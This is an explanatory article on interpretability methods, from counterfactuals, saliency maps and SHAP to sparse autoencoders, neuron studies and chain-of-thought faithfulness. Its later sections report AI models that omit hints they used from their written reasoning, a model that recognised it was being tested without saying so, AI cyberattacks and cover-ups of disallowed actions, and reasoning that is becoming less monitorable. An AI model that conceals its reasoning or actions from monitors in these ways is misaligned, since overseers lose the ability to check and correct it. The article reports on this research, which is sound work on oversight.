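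A counterfactual avoids dividing up credit. For an applicant x, it is the solution to a minimisation problem:

find the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 60

where f is the model's score, 60 is the pass mark and d measures how far the new application is from the real one. For the points score, the applicant with 55 points needs 5 more. If she raises her income by a and cuts her debt by b, both in thousands of pounds, the condition is a + 2b ≥ 5.

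The answer depends on the distance measure, d. If d counts pounds, the answer is the £2,500 cut in debt, and if it counts percentages, the answer is the £5,000 rise in income. With ordinary straight-line distance, √(a² + b²), it is £1,000 more income and £2,000 less debt. This combination is closer to her present situation than the debt cut alone (2.24 against 2.5), but she would have to change two things instead of one.

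Stefanowski writes that the properties researchers want from counterfactuals include closeness to the original case, few changes, advice the person can act on, and resemblance to real cases. These aims can conflict, so he and his colleagues run several methods at once and discard any counterfactual that another one beats on some criterion and matches on the rest. They then either show the user the remaining counterfactuals or pick the one closest to an ideal score on every criterion.

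In the postcode example, the smallest change that reverses the refusal is to set x1 to 0 and leave the postcode unchanged. But nobody in the records lives in district B without a missed payment, so a method restricted to realistic cases would change both inputs, and the result would look like advice to move house.

One advantage of counterfactuals over attributions is that anyone with access to the model can check the main claim by running the changed application. It's much harder to confirm that no smaller change would have worked, especially for a network with many inputs. The check also stops being valid when the lender retrains the model, so an applicant who has spent a year paying off debts may still be refused.

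### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

For a photograph, developers usually show attributions as a saliency map, a picture in which the pixels that matter most are brightest. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a very slight change to each pixel would change the output.

In 2018 Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used the randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to check whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an image-recognition network, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output. At every stage they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. They ran the same test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

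In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues trained the smaller networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels and did no better than chance on new pictures. The team then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

Plain gradient maps changed in both tests, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the last of the layers that detect visual patterns. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers were random. It acted much like an edge detector, which outlines objects in an image without using any model. A doctor who saw the outline of a tumour in such a map could believe that the network had relied on it, even though the outline would appear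 whatever the network had learned.

Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its map looked unchanged after many layers were randomized, because the outline of a bird was still visible. But the signs, which mark whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately. Methods of this kind multiply each gradient by the pixel's own value, so the image stays visible even when the gradients are noise.

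*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) narrows these findings by showing that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images and the task. It uses images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label, so a good map has to leave out the other. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and produced a visibly different map for a random one. The 2018 result therefore does not show that guided backpropagation fails in general, though it still rules out judging a map by how convincing it looks.

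Researchers still use the test on newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network, and reports that the maps changed a great deal when the model's weights were randomized. It concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model relies on. The test cannot establish that, because a method that computed the gradient correctly and then reversed every sign would also pass, despite being wrong about every pixel.

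### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. The interviewees cared most about whether the methods picked the same top inputs, put them in the same order and gave them the same sign. Twenty-four said that the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared.

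To measure how common such conflicts are, Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on records of 4,937 defendants, with seven inputs each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on credit data with 20 inputs, and more still on news articles, where for most pairs fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words held the same place in both rankings. Agreement varied most on photographs. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two gradient methods that scored single pixels showed almost no correlation (0.001).

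Some of this disagreement is less alarming than it sounds. The plain gradient consistently agreed with a smoothed version of it, and integrated gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies each input's value by its gradient. The conflict was between these two groups, and the points score illustrates a possible reason. The table shows three attributions for the applicant with 55 points, counting money in thousands of pounds.

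| Input | Gradient | Value × gradient | SHAP (independent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +1 | +40 | +5 |
| Debt | −2 | −20 | −4 |
| District B | −15 | −15 | −12 |

The gradient ranks district first and income last. Multiplying the gradient by each entry's value reverses that ranking, and SHAP gives a third ranking. All the numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient gives the effect of one more unit, value times gradient gives the points each entry adds to or takes from the total, and SHAP gives each entry's contribution compared with the average applicant's. Nobody would be misled here because the formula is simple enough to read, but a user of a neural network sees only the conflicting rankings.

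Users mostly have no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 24 or 25 practitioners and researchers (the paper gives both numbers) pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. When Kernel SHAP was one of two conflicting methods, they chose it 66.7% of the time.

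That was in 2022, and the more recent survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that practitioners still haven't settled on a common technique. Respondents who had used feature attribution named 16 different techniques between them.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This might help if it makes the model simpler around each case, which leaves the methods less to disagree about. But agreement alone is poor evidence that an explanation is right, because two methods can share a fault. Users who no longer see disagreement also lose a warning that an explanation may be wrong.

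### A proof that attributions can be no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that, for a large class of methods including SHAP and integrated gradients, it is unsafe to infer from the sign of an attribution how the output would change. With these methods, a positive score for income does not reliably mean that more income would raise the output.

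The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own part of the model alone.

Completeness causes most of the trouble. Suppose two networks score people on income alone, and both give an applicant who earns about £40,000 a score of 55, against an average of 60. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be the difference, −5, in both cases. But near £40,000 one network's score rises with income and the other's falls, so the attribution doesn't show whether a pay rise would help her. She wants to know how the score changes close to her own income, and the attribution depends instead on how the network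 scores everybody else.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same problem arises with any number of inputs. A user might use an attribution to decide whether the model's output is rising or falling near the applicant. If the user's rule recognises every falling model at least 80% of the time, it recognises some rising models at most 20% of the time. Ignoring the attribution and answering "falling" at random 80% of the time would do as well.

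The proof assumes that the input can vary around the applicant's value and that some of the baseline lies outside that range. Income meets this condition, but a yes-or-no input such as the postcode in the earlier example doesn't, so the theorem doesn't cover that case. The proof also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with different behaviour further away. Moderately sized neural networks are flexible enough, but a points score isn't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models.

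Because this may be a worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on real data, using five datasets of tables, including credit approvals, and three of images. For each dataset they trained 10 networks, took 20 test cases and moved one input up and down to see how the output changed. They then checked whether the attributions predicted the direction of the change, and whether they identified the inputs to which the output was sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The results on tables are stronger evidence, because the images were a severe test: each input was a single pixel, and few users need to know what one pixel does.

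The mistake also occurs outside experiments. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. But the values can also be close to zero because positive and negative effects cancel in the average.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions fail even for some very simple functions if the inputs include one correlated group, and proposes scoring groups of inputs together. In the postcode example, the missed payment and the postcode would share a single score of 0.5 under either replacement rule. This would remove the conflict, but the score would no longer show whether the model used the postcode.

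### Questions with answers that someone can check

Defenders of these methods argue that many of the failures come from using the answer to one question as the answer to another. Chen and colleagues defend both replacement rules on these grounds. Bilodeau and colleagues also see a use for explanation. They show that the plain gradient reliably detects whether a model responds to a small enough change in an input, and that a user interested in a larger change can simply try that change many times.

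They also calculate how many tests this takes. Suppose the user wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in an input can move the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. By their formula, testing five random changes to one input detects such a response more than 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. For ten inputs that may act in combination, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the number of tests rises to roughly 20,000. That is practical for a credit model, but the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

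The lender can therefore answer several of the applicant's questions with confidence. It can change her district, run the application again and tell her whether her address made the difference. It can confirm that £2,500 less debt would have been enough before telling her so by letter. If she asks why she scored lower than most people, SHAP with independent replacement gives an exact breakdown, which the lender can use as long as the letter doesn't present it as advice.

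But the defence holds only if users know which question they are asking and which method fits it, and the evidence from practitioners suggests that many don't. It also requires access to the model. The applicant can't rerun her own application, so she depends on the lender, or an auditor with the same access, to run the right test and report the result honestly.

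## Can researchers read what happens inside a large language model?

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals relate a model's inputs to its outputs without examining its internal workings. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to identify the internal parts of a neural network and the computations those parts carry out, so that they can explain how a language model got from a question to its answer.

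### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer uses the list to compute amounts that it adds to those numbers. Many of these additions come from units called neurons. A neuron computes one number from the list, called its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the list in proportion to that activation.

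Many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated, although researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Freiesleben and colleagues reproduce an example from an image model, a unit that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that hold five concepts. Suppose the concepts are points spaced 72 degrees apart on a circle, and the two neurons' values are a point's horizontal and vertical coordinates. "Dog" is then (1, 0), "apple" is (0.31, 0.95) and "heart" is (−0.81, 0.59). To measure how strongly a concept is present, a later layer multiplies the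 neurons' values by that concept's coordinates and adds the results. When only "dog" is present, the result is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for "apple" and negative for "heart", so a layer that ignores anything below 0.5 correctly detects only "dog".

If "dog" and "heart" occur together, the neurons' values add up to (0.19, 0.59). The reading for apple is then 0.62, while those for dog and heart are only 0.19 each, so the layer wrongly detects an apple. The scheme therefore works only when concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs in most text. Anyone who studied the first neuron alone would see its value rise for dogs, rise a little for apples and fall for hearts, with no apparent reason.

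### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are combinations of neurons, researchers need a way to find the combinations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns them from recordings of the first. Its encoder turns a list x of perhaps 4,000 numbers into a much longer list f of perhaps 64,000 feature activations:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

W₁ and b₁ are learned numbers, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original list from the features:

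x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the combination of neurons that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts all these numbers over a very large number of recordings to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second penalizes the total activation of the features, which pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers also fix the length of each column, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

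An SAE for the five concepts could double each concept's coordinates to get the encoder weights and use −1 as the constant. For "dog" alone, the dog feature gets 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, and apple gets 2 × 0.31 − 1 = −0.38, which becomes zero. The other three features also get zero. The decoder multiplies the dog column (1, 0) by 1 and rebuilds the activity exactly. For "dog" and "heart" together, only the apple feature is active, at 0.24. The SAE makes the same error as the network and rebuilds the activity badly.

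The loss doesn't measure what features mean, so researchers have to name them afterwards, by reading the passages that activate each one most or by having a language model write a label. They can then test a label with steering, which adds the feature's column to the model's activity, and check whether the model's output changes as expected from the label.

Researchers must also choose λ and the number of features, and different choices produce different features. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford commentary, repeats the complaint that training SAEs is more art than science. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that mapped the same model reported different maps, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God", for example, might respond to any awe-inspiring text,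 or to text with no logical connection to religion.

### Linking features into a computation

A list of features says which concepts are present in a model but not how it uses them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, addressed this with attribution graphs, which they drew for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The method has four steps:

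1. The researchers train a relative of the SAE called a transcoder. It takes the input to a layer's neurons and predicts what the neurons will add, so its features can stand in for the neurons.
2. They run one prompt and record the active features. They hold attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, exactly as it was in the original run, and add a correction for whatever the transcoder got wrong. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features.
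3. They draw an arrow from feature A to feature B whose strength is A's activation times the weight that connects them. If A is active at 3 and the weight is 0.5, the arrow has a strength of 1.5.
4. They delete the weak arrows, group similar features by hand, and test the resulting account by suppressing or boosting those features in the original model.

In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, then to features that favour the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because the researchers predicted the effect of a change and then observed it. In another example, the model was writing a rhyming couplet, and features for the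 rhyme word "rabbit" were active before it began the line ending in that word.

The model answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59, and the graph showed two parallel routes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible, but it didn't match the computation in the graph.

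Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers judged for themselves what counted as insight, and their published examples come from the successful quarter. Even for those prompts, a graph covers only part of the computation. It takes attention as given, so it can't show why the model attended to "Dallas", and the correction terms contain whatever the transcoder missed. In companion work on a smaller model, the network built from transcoder features predicted the same most likely next token as the original only about half the time.

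### Do the features beat simpler tools?

Training an SAE takes a lot of computation, so researchers have asked whether SAEs outperform methods that need less. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called AxBench to compare them on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Its detection test measures how well a method distinguishes passages that contain a concept from passages that don't. The score is the chance that a passage with the concept outranks one without it, so guessing gets 0.5. A very simple method, which subtracts the model's average activity on passages without the concept from its average activity on passages with it, scored about 0.94, while SAE features scored about 0.70.

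The other part tests steering. A language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89, and steering with SAE features scored about 0.17.

Some of the detection gap came from bad feature labels. AxBench had picked SAE features by their automatic descriptions. When the researchers instead used labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, detection scores rose above 0.9, but steering did not improve.

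Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar results in March 2025. They tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity, including kinds of request absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe, which weights and adds up the raw activity much as a points score does, performed almost perfectly on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds. A probe restricted to one SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

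The team then gave SAEs a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and his colleagues described a wider shift over the previous year away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where they can measure progress.

Both sets of tests used concepts that the researchers had chosen in advance and could illustrate with labelled examples. Unlike a probe, an SAE doesn't need such examples, so it may still help researchers notice a concept that nobody thought to look for, provided someone then confirms it by another method. The results are stronger evidence against using SAEs for detection and control than against using them to generate hypotheses.

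Another experiment raises doubts about the usual evidence that SAE features are real. Adebayo and colleagues had randomised image networks to see whether saliency maps changed. Another team applied the same idea to SAEs by training them on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. On the usual summary measures, such as how well automatic labels predict where a feature is active, these SAEs often scored about as well as SAEs from trained models. This may be because a random network preserves patterns in the text, which an SAE can then recover.

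Some features from trained models clearly came from learned computation. But a good average score doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found such features, so researchers need to compare each result with what the same procedure finds in a random network.

### Several mechanisms can fit one behaviour

Suppose researchers solve these problems and find a mechanism that reproduces a model's behaviour. It may not be the only one that does.

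Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) examined this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One task was exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. A network could compute it in at least two ways:

- It could check that A or B is true, and that they are not both true.
- It could check for "A without B" and for "B without A", and accept either.

The two accounts agree on all four possible inputs, so testing outputs cannot show which is correct. Looking inside the network should help, because only the first account requires a part that detects "both true". But Méloux and colleagues found dozens of subnetworks that each reproduced the full network's outputs, and typically hundreds of consistent ways to interpret a single subnetwork as logic. Many incompatible accounts also passed tests that changed internal values and checked whether the output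 changed as the account predicted.

These networks were tiny. Fewer explanations may fit a large model in practice, because researchers can test each one on many more inputs, but a large model also contains far more subnetworks than anyone can search. The Dallas experiment is therefore better evidence that changing the Texas features changes the answer than that the whole graph is the one correct account. Knowing the effect of that change may be enough for users who only need to predict what an intervention will do, but ruling out any other route to the same answer would take much more evidence.

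### Are neural networks already clean?

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the older view, but in October 2026 he argued that the field had abandoned neurons too soon. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, rejects superposition as the explanation for the most famous polysemantic neurons. If he is right, researchers can study a network's own parts directly, without first training an SAE to untangle them.

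Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now reads it as a detector of pointed, V-like shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Those further cases matter because a theme that also predicts which new pictures the neuron will ignore has passed a test, unlike one that anyone could invent to link two pictures after seeing them.

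He attributes the rest of the mess in that network to ordinary causes, namely a design that overloaded the later layers and weak tools for viewing neurons. He finds that after later improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, up from almost none.

For neurons that still seem to have several meanings, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's meaning branches out during training. One language neuron responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". On this account, the meanings that share a neuron are related, if sometimes distantly, whereas superposition implies that they are unrelated and share a neuron only because they rarely occur together.

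The most widely repeated figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one direction of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A neuron in these models multiplies two numbers together, so its activation can be strong in either direction, and the audit counts each direction separately.

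The 90% isn't comparable to a figure of 1.7% from 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, though some commentators set the two side by side. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, then predicted from the description alone how active the neuron would be at each token. For 1.7% of the neurons, the predictions scored above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match with the real activity. Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL with newer tools and, according to Hindustan Times, finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

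| | 2023 | 2026, same model | 2026, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What was counted | All 307,200 neurons | 500 sampled neurons | Neuron poles |
| Standard | Description predicts activity token by token | One main meaning | One main job |
| Share that met it | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The 70% figure accounts for the difference between models but not the difference in standards. A neuron can have one main meaning and still be active in many places that the description fails to predict. If a neuron's positive direction tracks legal terms and its negative direction tracks recipes, it would count as two clean poles, but a study of whole neurons might call it polysemantic. The newer tools are also much better, so part of the rise probably reflects better descriptions of the same neurons. Nobody can tell how large that part is until someone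 applies one standard to both periods.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has a related objection. He calls the work interesting but thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still seem to him to have more than one meaning. Some OpenAI employees were far more enthusiastic, and one suggested the work might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. However, OpenAI and the company had been discussing an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

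### What Goodfire measured next

The companion paper of 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), uses stricter tests and a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it doesn't directly check the 90% figure. The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability the model gives the correct next token would fall from about 13.5% to 12.8%.

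This suggests that strong activations account for most of the model's performance on ordinary text, which helps researchers because those activations are also the easiest to describe. But an average over ordinary text is a poor measure of rare behaviour. A weak activation that matters in one conversation in a million would hardly affect the loss, even though a safety researcher may care about that conversation.

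Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped these connections into modes, or distinct roles. Most neurons had only one mode, or one with far larger effects than the others. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, and that the label can depend on what someone counts as a single concept.

The researchers also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested them in several ways:

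- *Detection.* A judge model used a description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. Random text makes this fairly easy. A neuron for Colorado with the overly broad description "US states" would probably still pass, since few random passages mention any state.
- *Simulation.* The researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations that a model had guessed from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this recovered 73% of the damage that any such substitution could have repaired. It is the more demanding test, and it leaves about a quarter of the effect unexplained.
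- *Writing new text.* The agents used descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Independent work partly supports this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what those neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, responds to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of a Gospel. The questions look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", which is the Gospel author's name and part of the program's name, John the Ripper. An earlier automatic description of the neuron, based on what activates it, doesn't mention John.

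Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. Facts were harder to locate, because it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

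The John neuron also shows why the dispute over how to count a neuron's functions is hard to settle. It has one function if we count what it writes and at least two if we count the situations in which the model uses it, and both counts are correct. An engineer who wants to stop the model from producing "John" needs to know what the neuron writes. Someone asking why the model answered a question about the Gospels as it did needs to know when the model uses the neuron, along with a lot of other information about the model.

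### What a described neuron leaves unexplained

Even a perfect description of every neuron would leave out how neurons work together. In Nanda's deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which make about 47 billion pairs. There are even more groups of three, and many models now in use are much larger. Researchers can't test every combination, so they have to decide which ones are worth testing.

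Cammarata expects scale to help because he thinks each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, and larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. Tigges and colleagues offer some support by using connections between neurons to identify their roles. But most of their main tests concern one neuron at a time. The tests don't yet show that someone with a complete set of descriptions could predict what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation, which is closer to what a regulator or a hospital would want to know.

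These results weaken the claim that studying individual neurons is hopeless, but they don't rule out superposition in language models. A network could do most of its common work with neurons that have one main role and still store rarer concepts in combinations of weak activations, which the sparsity test would mostly miss.

### Anthropic's move to nearer-term uses

Seven weeks after Cammarata's essay, Anthropic described a move away from the full account he hoped for. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) reports that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways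 of describing what a model is doing at a higher level than single components.

Part of the reason is that developers now have actual misbehaviour to investigate. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. An investigator wants to know what a model was responding to when it acted, and can make progress on that without a map of the whole network. (Investigators can also combine internal evidence with searches of the training data.)

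Newer tools reflect this aim. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that SAEs and attribution graphs produce complex outputs that "don't speak for themselves", and presents a method that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, researchers using the method found signs that the model had recognised it was being tested but had not said so. Sentences are easier to read than feature lists, but people also believe fluent sentences more readily, which makes the old danger of plausible but unfaithful explanations more serious. To test an explanation, researchers still need to change the activity it describes and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

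Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried another approach in July 2026, called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each internal number changed slightly. The lens therefore extends the gradients behind saliency maps to the inside of the network. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the researchers found that a model has a small "workspace" of concepts it could put into words, and that it uses these concepts to reason over several steps. More automatic processing takes place outside the workspace.

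If this result holds across models, investigators have a reason to look in the workspace first. An intermediate step such as "Texas" should appear there even when the model never writes it. But investigators would learn little from the workspace about the model's automatic processing, so they might miss a bias that operates automatically.

### Can a model's written reasoning serve as its explanation?

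Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is by far the easiest account of a model's behaviour to read, and reading it requires no access to the network's internals. But it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, as the example of adding 36 and 59 suggests.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint about the answer and once with one. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. Others suggested something improper, such as access to the answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. They also corrected for switches due to chance.

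Suppose the lender has a language model recommend decisions on loans, and one file contains a former employee's note that says "refuse". The model recommends refusal, but it recommends approval when researchers remove the note. If its reasoning for the refusal mentions only the applicant's debts, it has left out the note that changed the recommendation. Researchers can detect this omission without a theory of the model's internals, because they know what they changed.

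Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned using the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and that of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in 39%. For improper hints, the shares were lower, at 20% and 29%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Training that rewarded correct answers made these mentions more common at first, but their share levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

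These models are now old, and the test covers only one kind of omission. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, because copying an answer requires no intermediate steps. On a problem with many steps, the model may need the written text to hold its intermediate results. Chain of thought could therefore be a poor guide to small influences on an answer but still help researchers notice a long, complicated plan.

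Newer models weaken that defence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitorability is how well someone can detect a model's behaviour, especially bad behaviour, from what it writes. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a monitor can succeed with an incomplete account that includes the warning signs.

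Both reports come from the developers themselves, and they measure different things. Showing that a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning doesn't show how often it does so when it is free to write. But both findings weaken the case for expecting difficult reasoning to appear in the text a model writes.

Lindsey gives this as a reason to develop monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. Developers can adapt the planted-hint test to validate such a monitor. They put a known influence into the model's input, confirm that it changed the answer, and count how often the monitor detects it when the written reasoning doesn't mention it. Checking only that the monitor agrees with the chain of thought isn't enough, because developers most need the monitor when the chain of thought leaves something out.

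## How much of a model's behaviour is settled by its data?

Developers can't yet understand most of what happens inside a large network, but they choose the data it learns from. Some researchers therefore argue that the surest way to improve a model is to improve its data, an approach they call data-centric AI. Developers who take this approach keep the code fixed and work on the data, while model-centric developers keep the data fixed and adjust the network or its training.

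### Two weeks at a steel plant

The best-known case comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded Landing AI, which makes software for industrial inspection. Ng (2021), in *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng*, described a plant that used a model to recognise 39 types of defect in sheets of steel. The model was 76% accurate, and the plant wanted 90%. Several teams tuned the model and tried other network designs for months without improvement. Then one of Ng's engineers worked on the data with the plant, and accuracy passed 90% in about two weeks.

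One of the problems was inconsistent labelling. About 30 of the plant's 10,000 images showed loose specks of lubricant, and two people had drawn boxes around the specks in different ways. Neither way was wrong, but a model that learned one would be scored as mistaken on images labelled the other way.

Ng gives a statistical reason why consistent labelling helps. Suppose labellers call a pill defective whenever it has a scratch longer than 2.5 mm. The model only has to find that threshold, and theory suggests its error can shrink in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. If labellers apply no clear rule, the part of the error that more data could remove may shrink only in proportion to 1/√m. Cutting that part to a tenth then takes 100 times as much data instead of 10 times.

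The steel case is an anecdote from a company with a product to sell, and different people did the two kinds of work. The lubricant labels can't account for much of the 14-point gain. They affected 0.3% of the images, and even if the plant gave all 39 defect types equal weight, perfecting one type would add at most 2.6 percentage points, so the engineer presumably fixed many other labels too. Landing AI's *Steel Inspection* (2021) gives the earlier accuracy as 70% to 80%, below what the plant achieved with manual inspection.

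Ng says clean labels matter most when a developer has 50 or 100 examples of something. Developers at consumer internet companies with 100 million images, he says, could feed in noisy data and let the errors average out.

His method also depends on the model, because he decides which data to fix by looking at where the model fails. *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*, from an MIT course, recommends that developers work on both the data and the model by training a first model, using it to improve the dataset, and only then trying other models.

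### Wrong answers in the test

Test data can contain wrong labels too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports a search for label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. The researchers flagged an example if a model that hadn't trained on it strongly favoured a different label. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where workers judged only a sample. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

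The workers confirmed about half of the flags. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% in QuickDraw, a set of 50 million sketches. In ImageNet, the standard collection for image recognition, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images.

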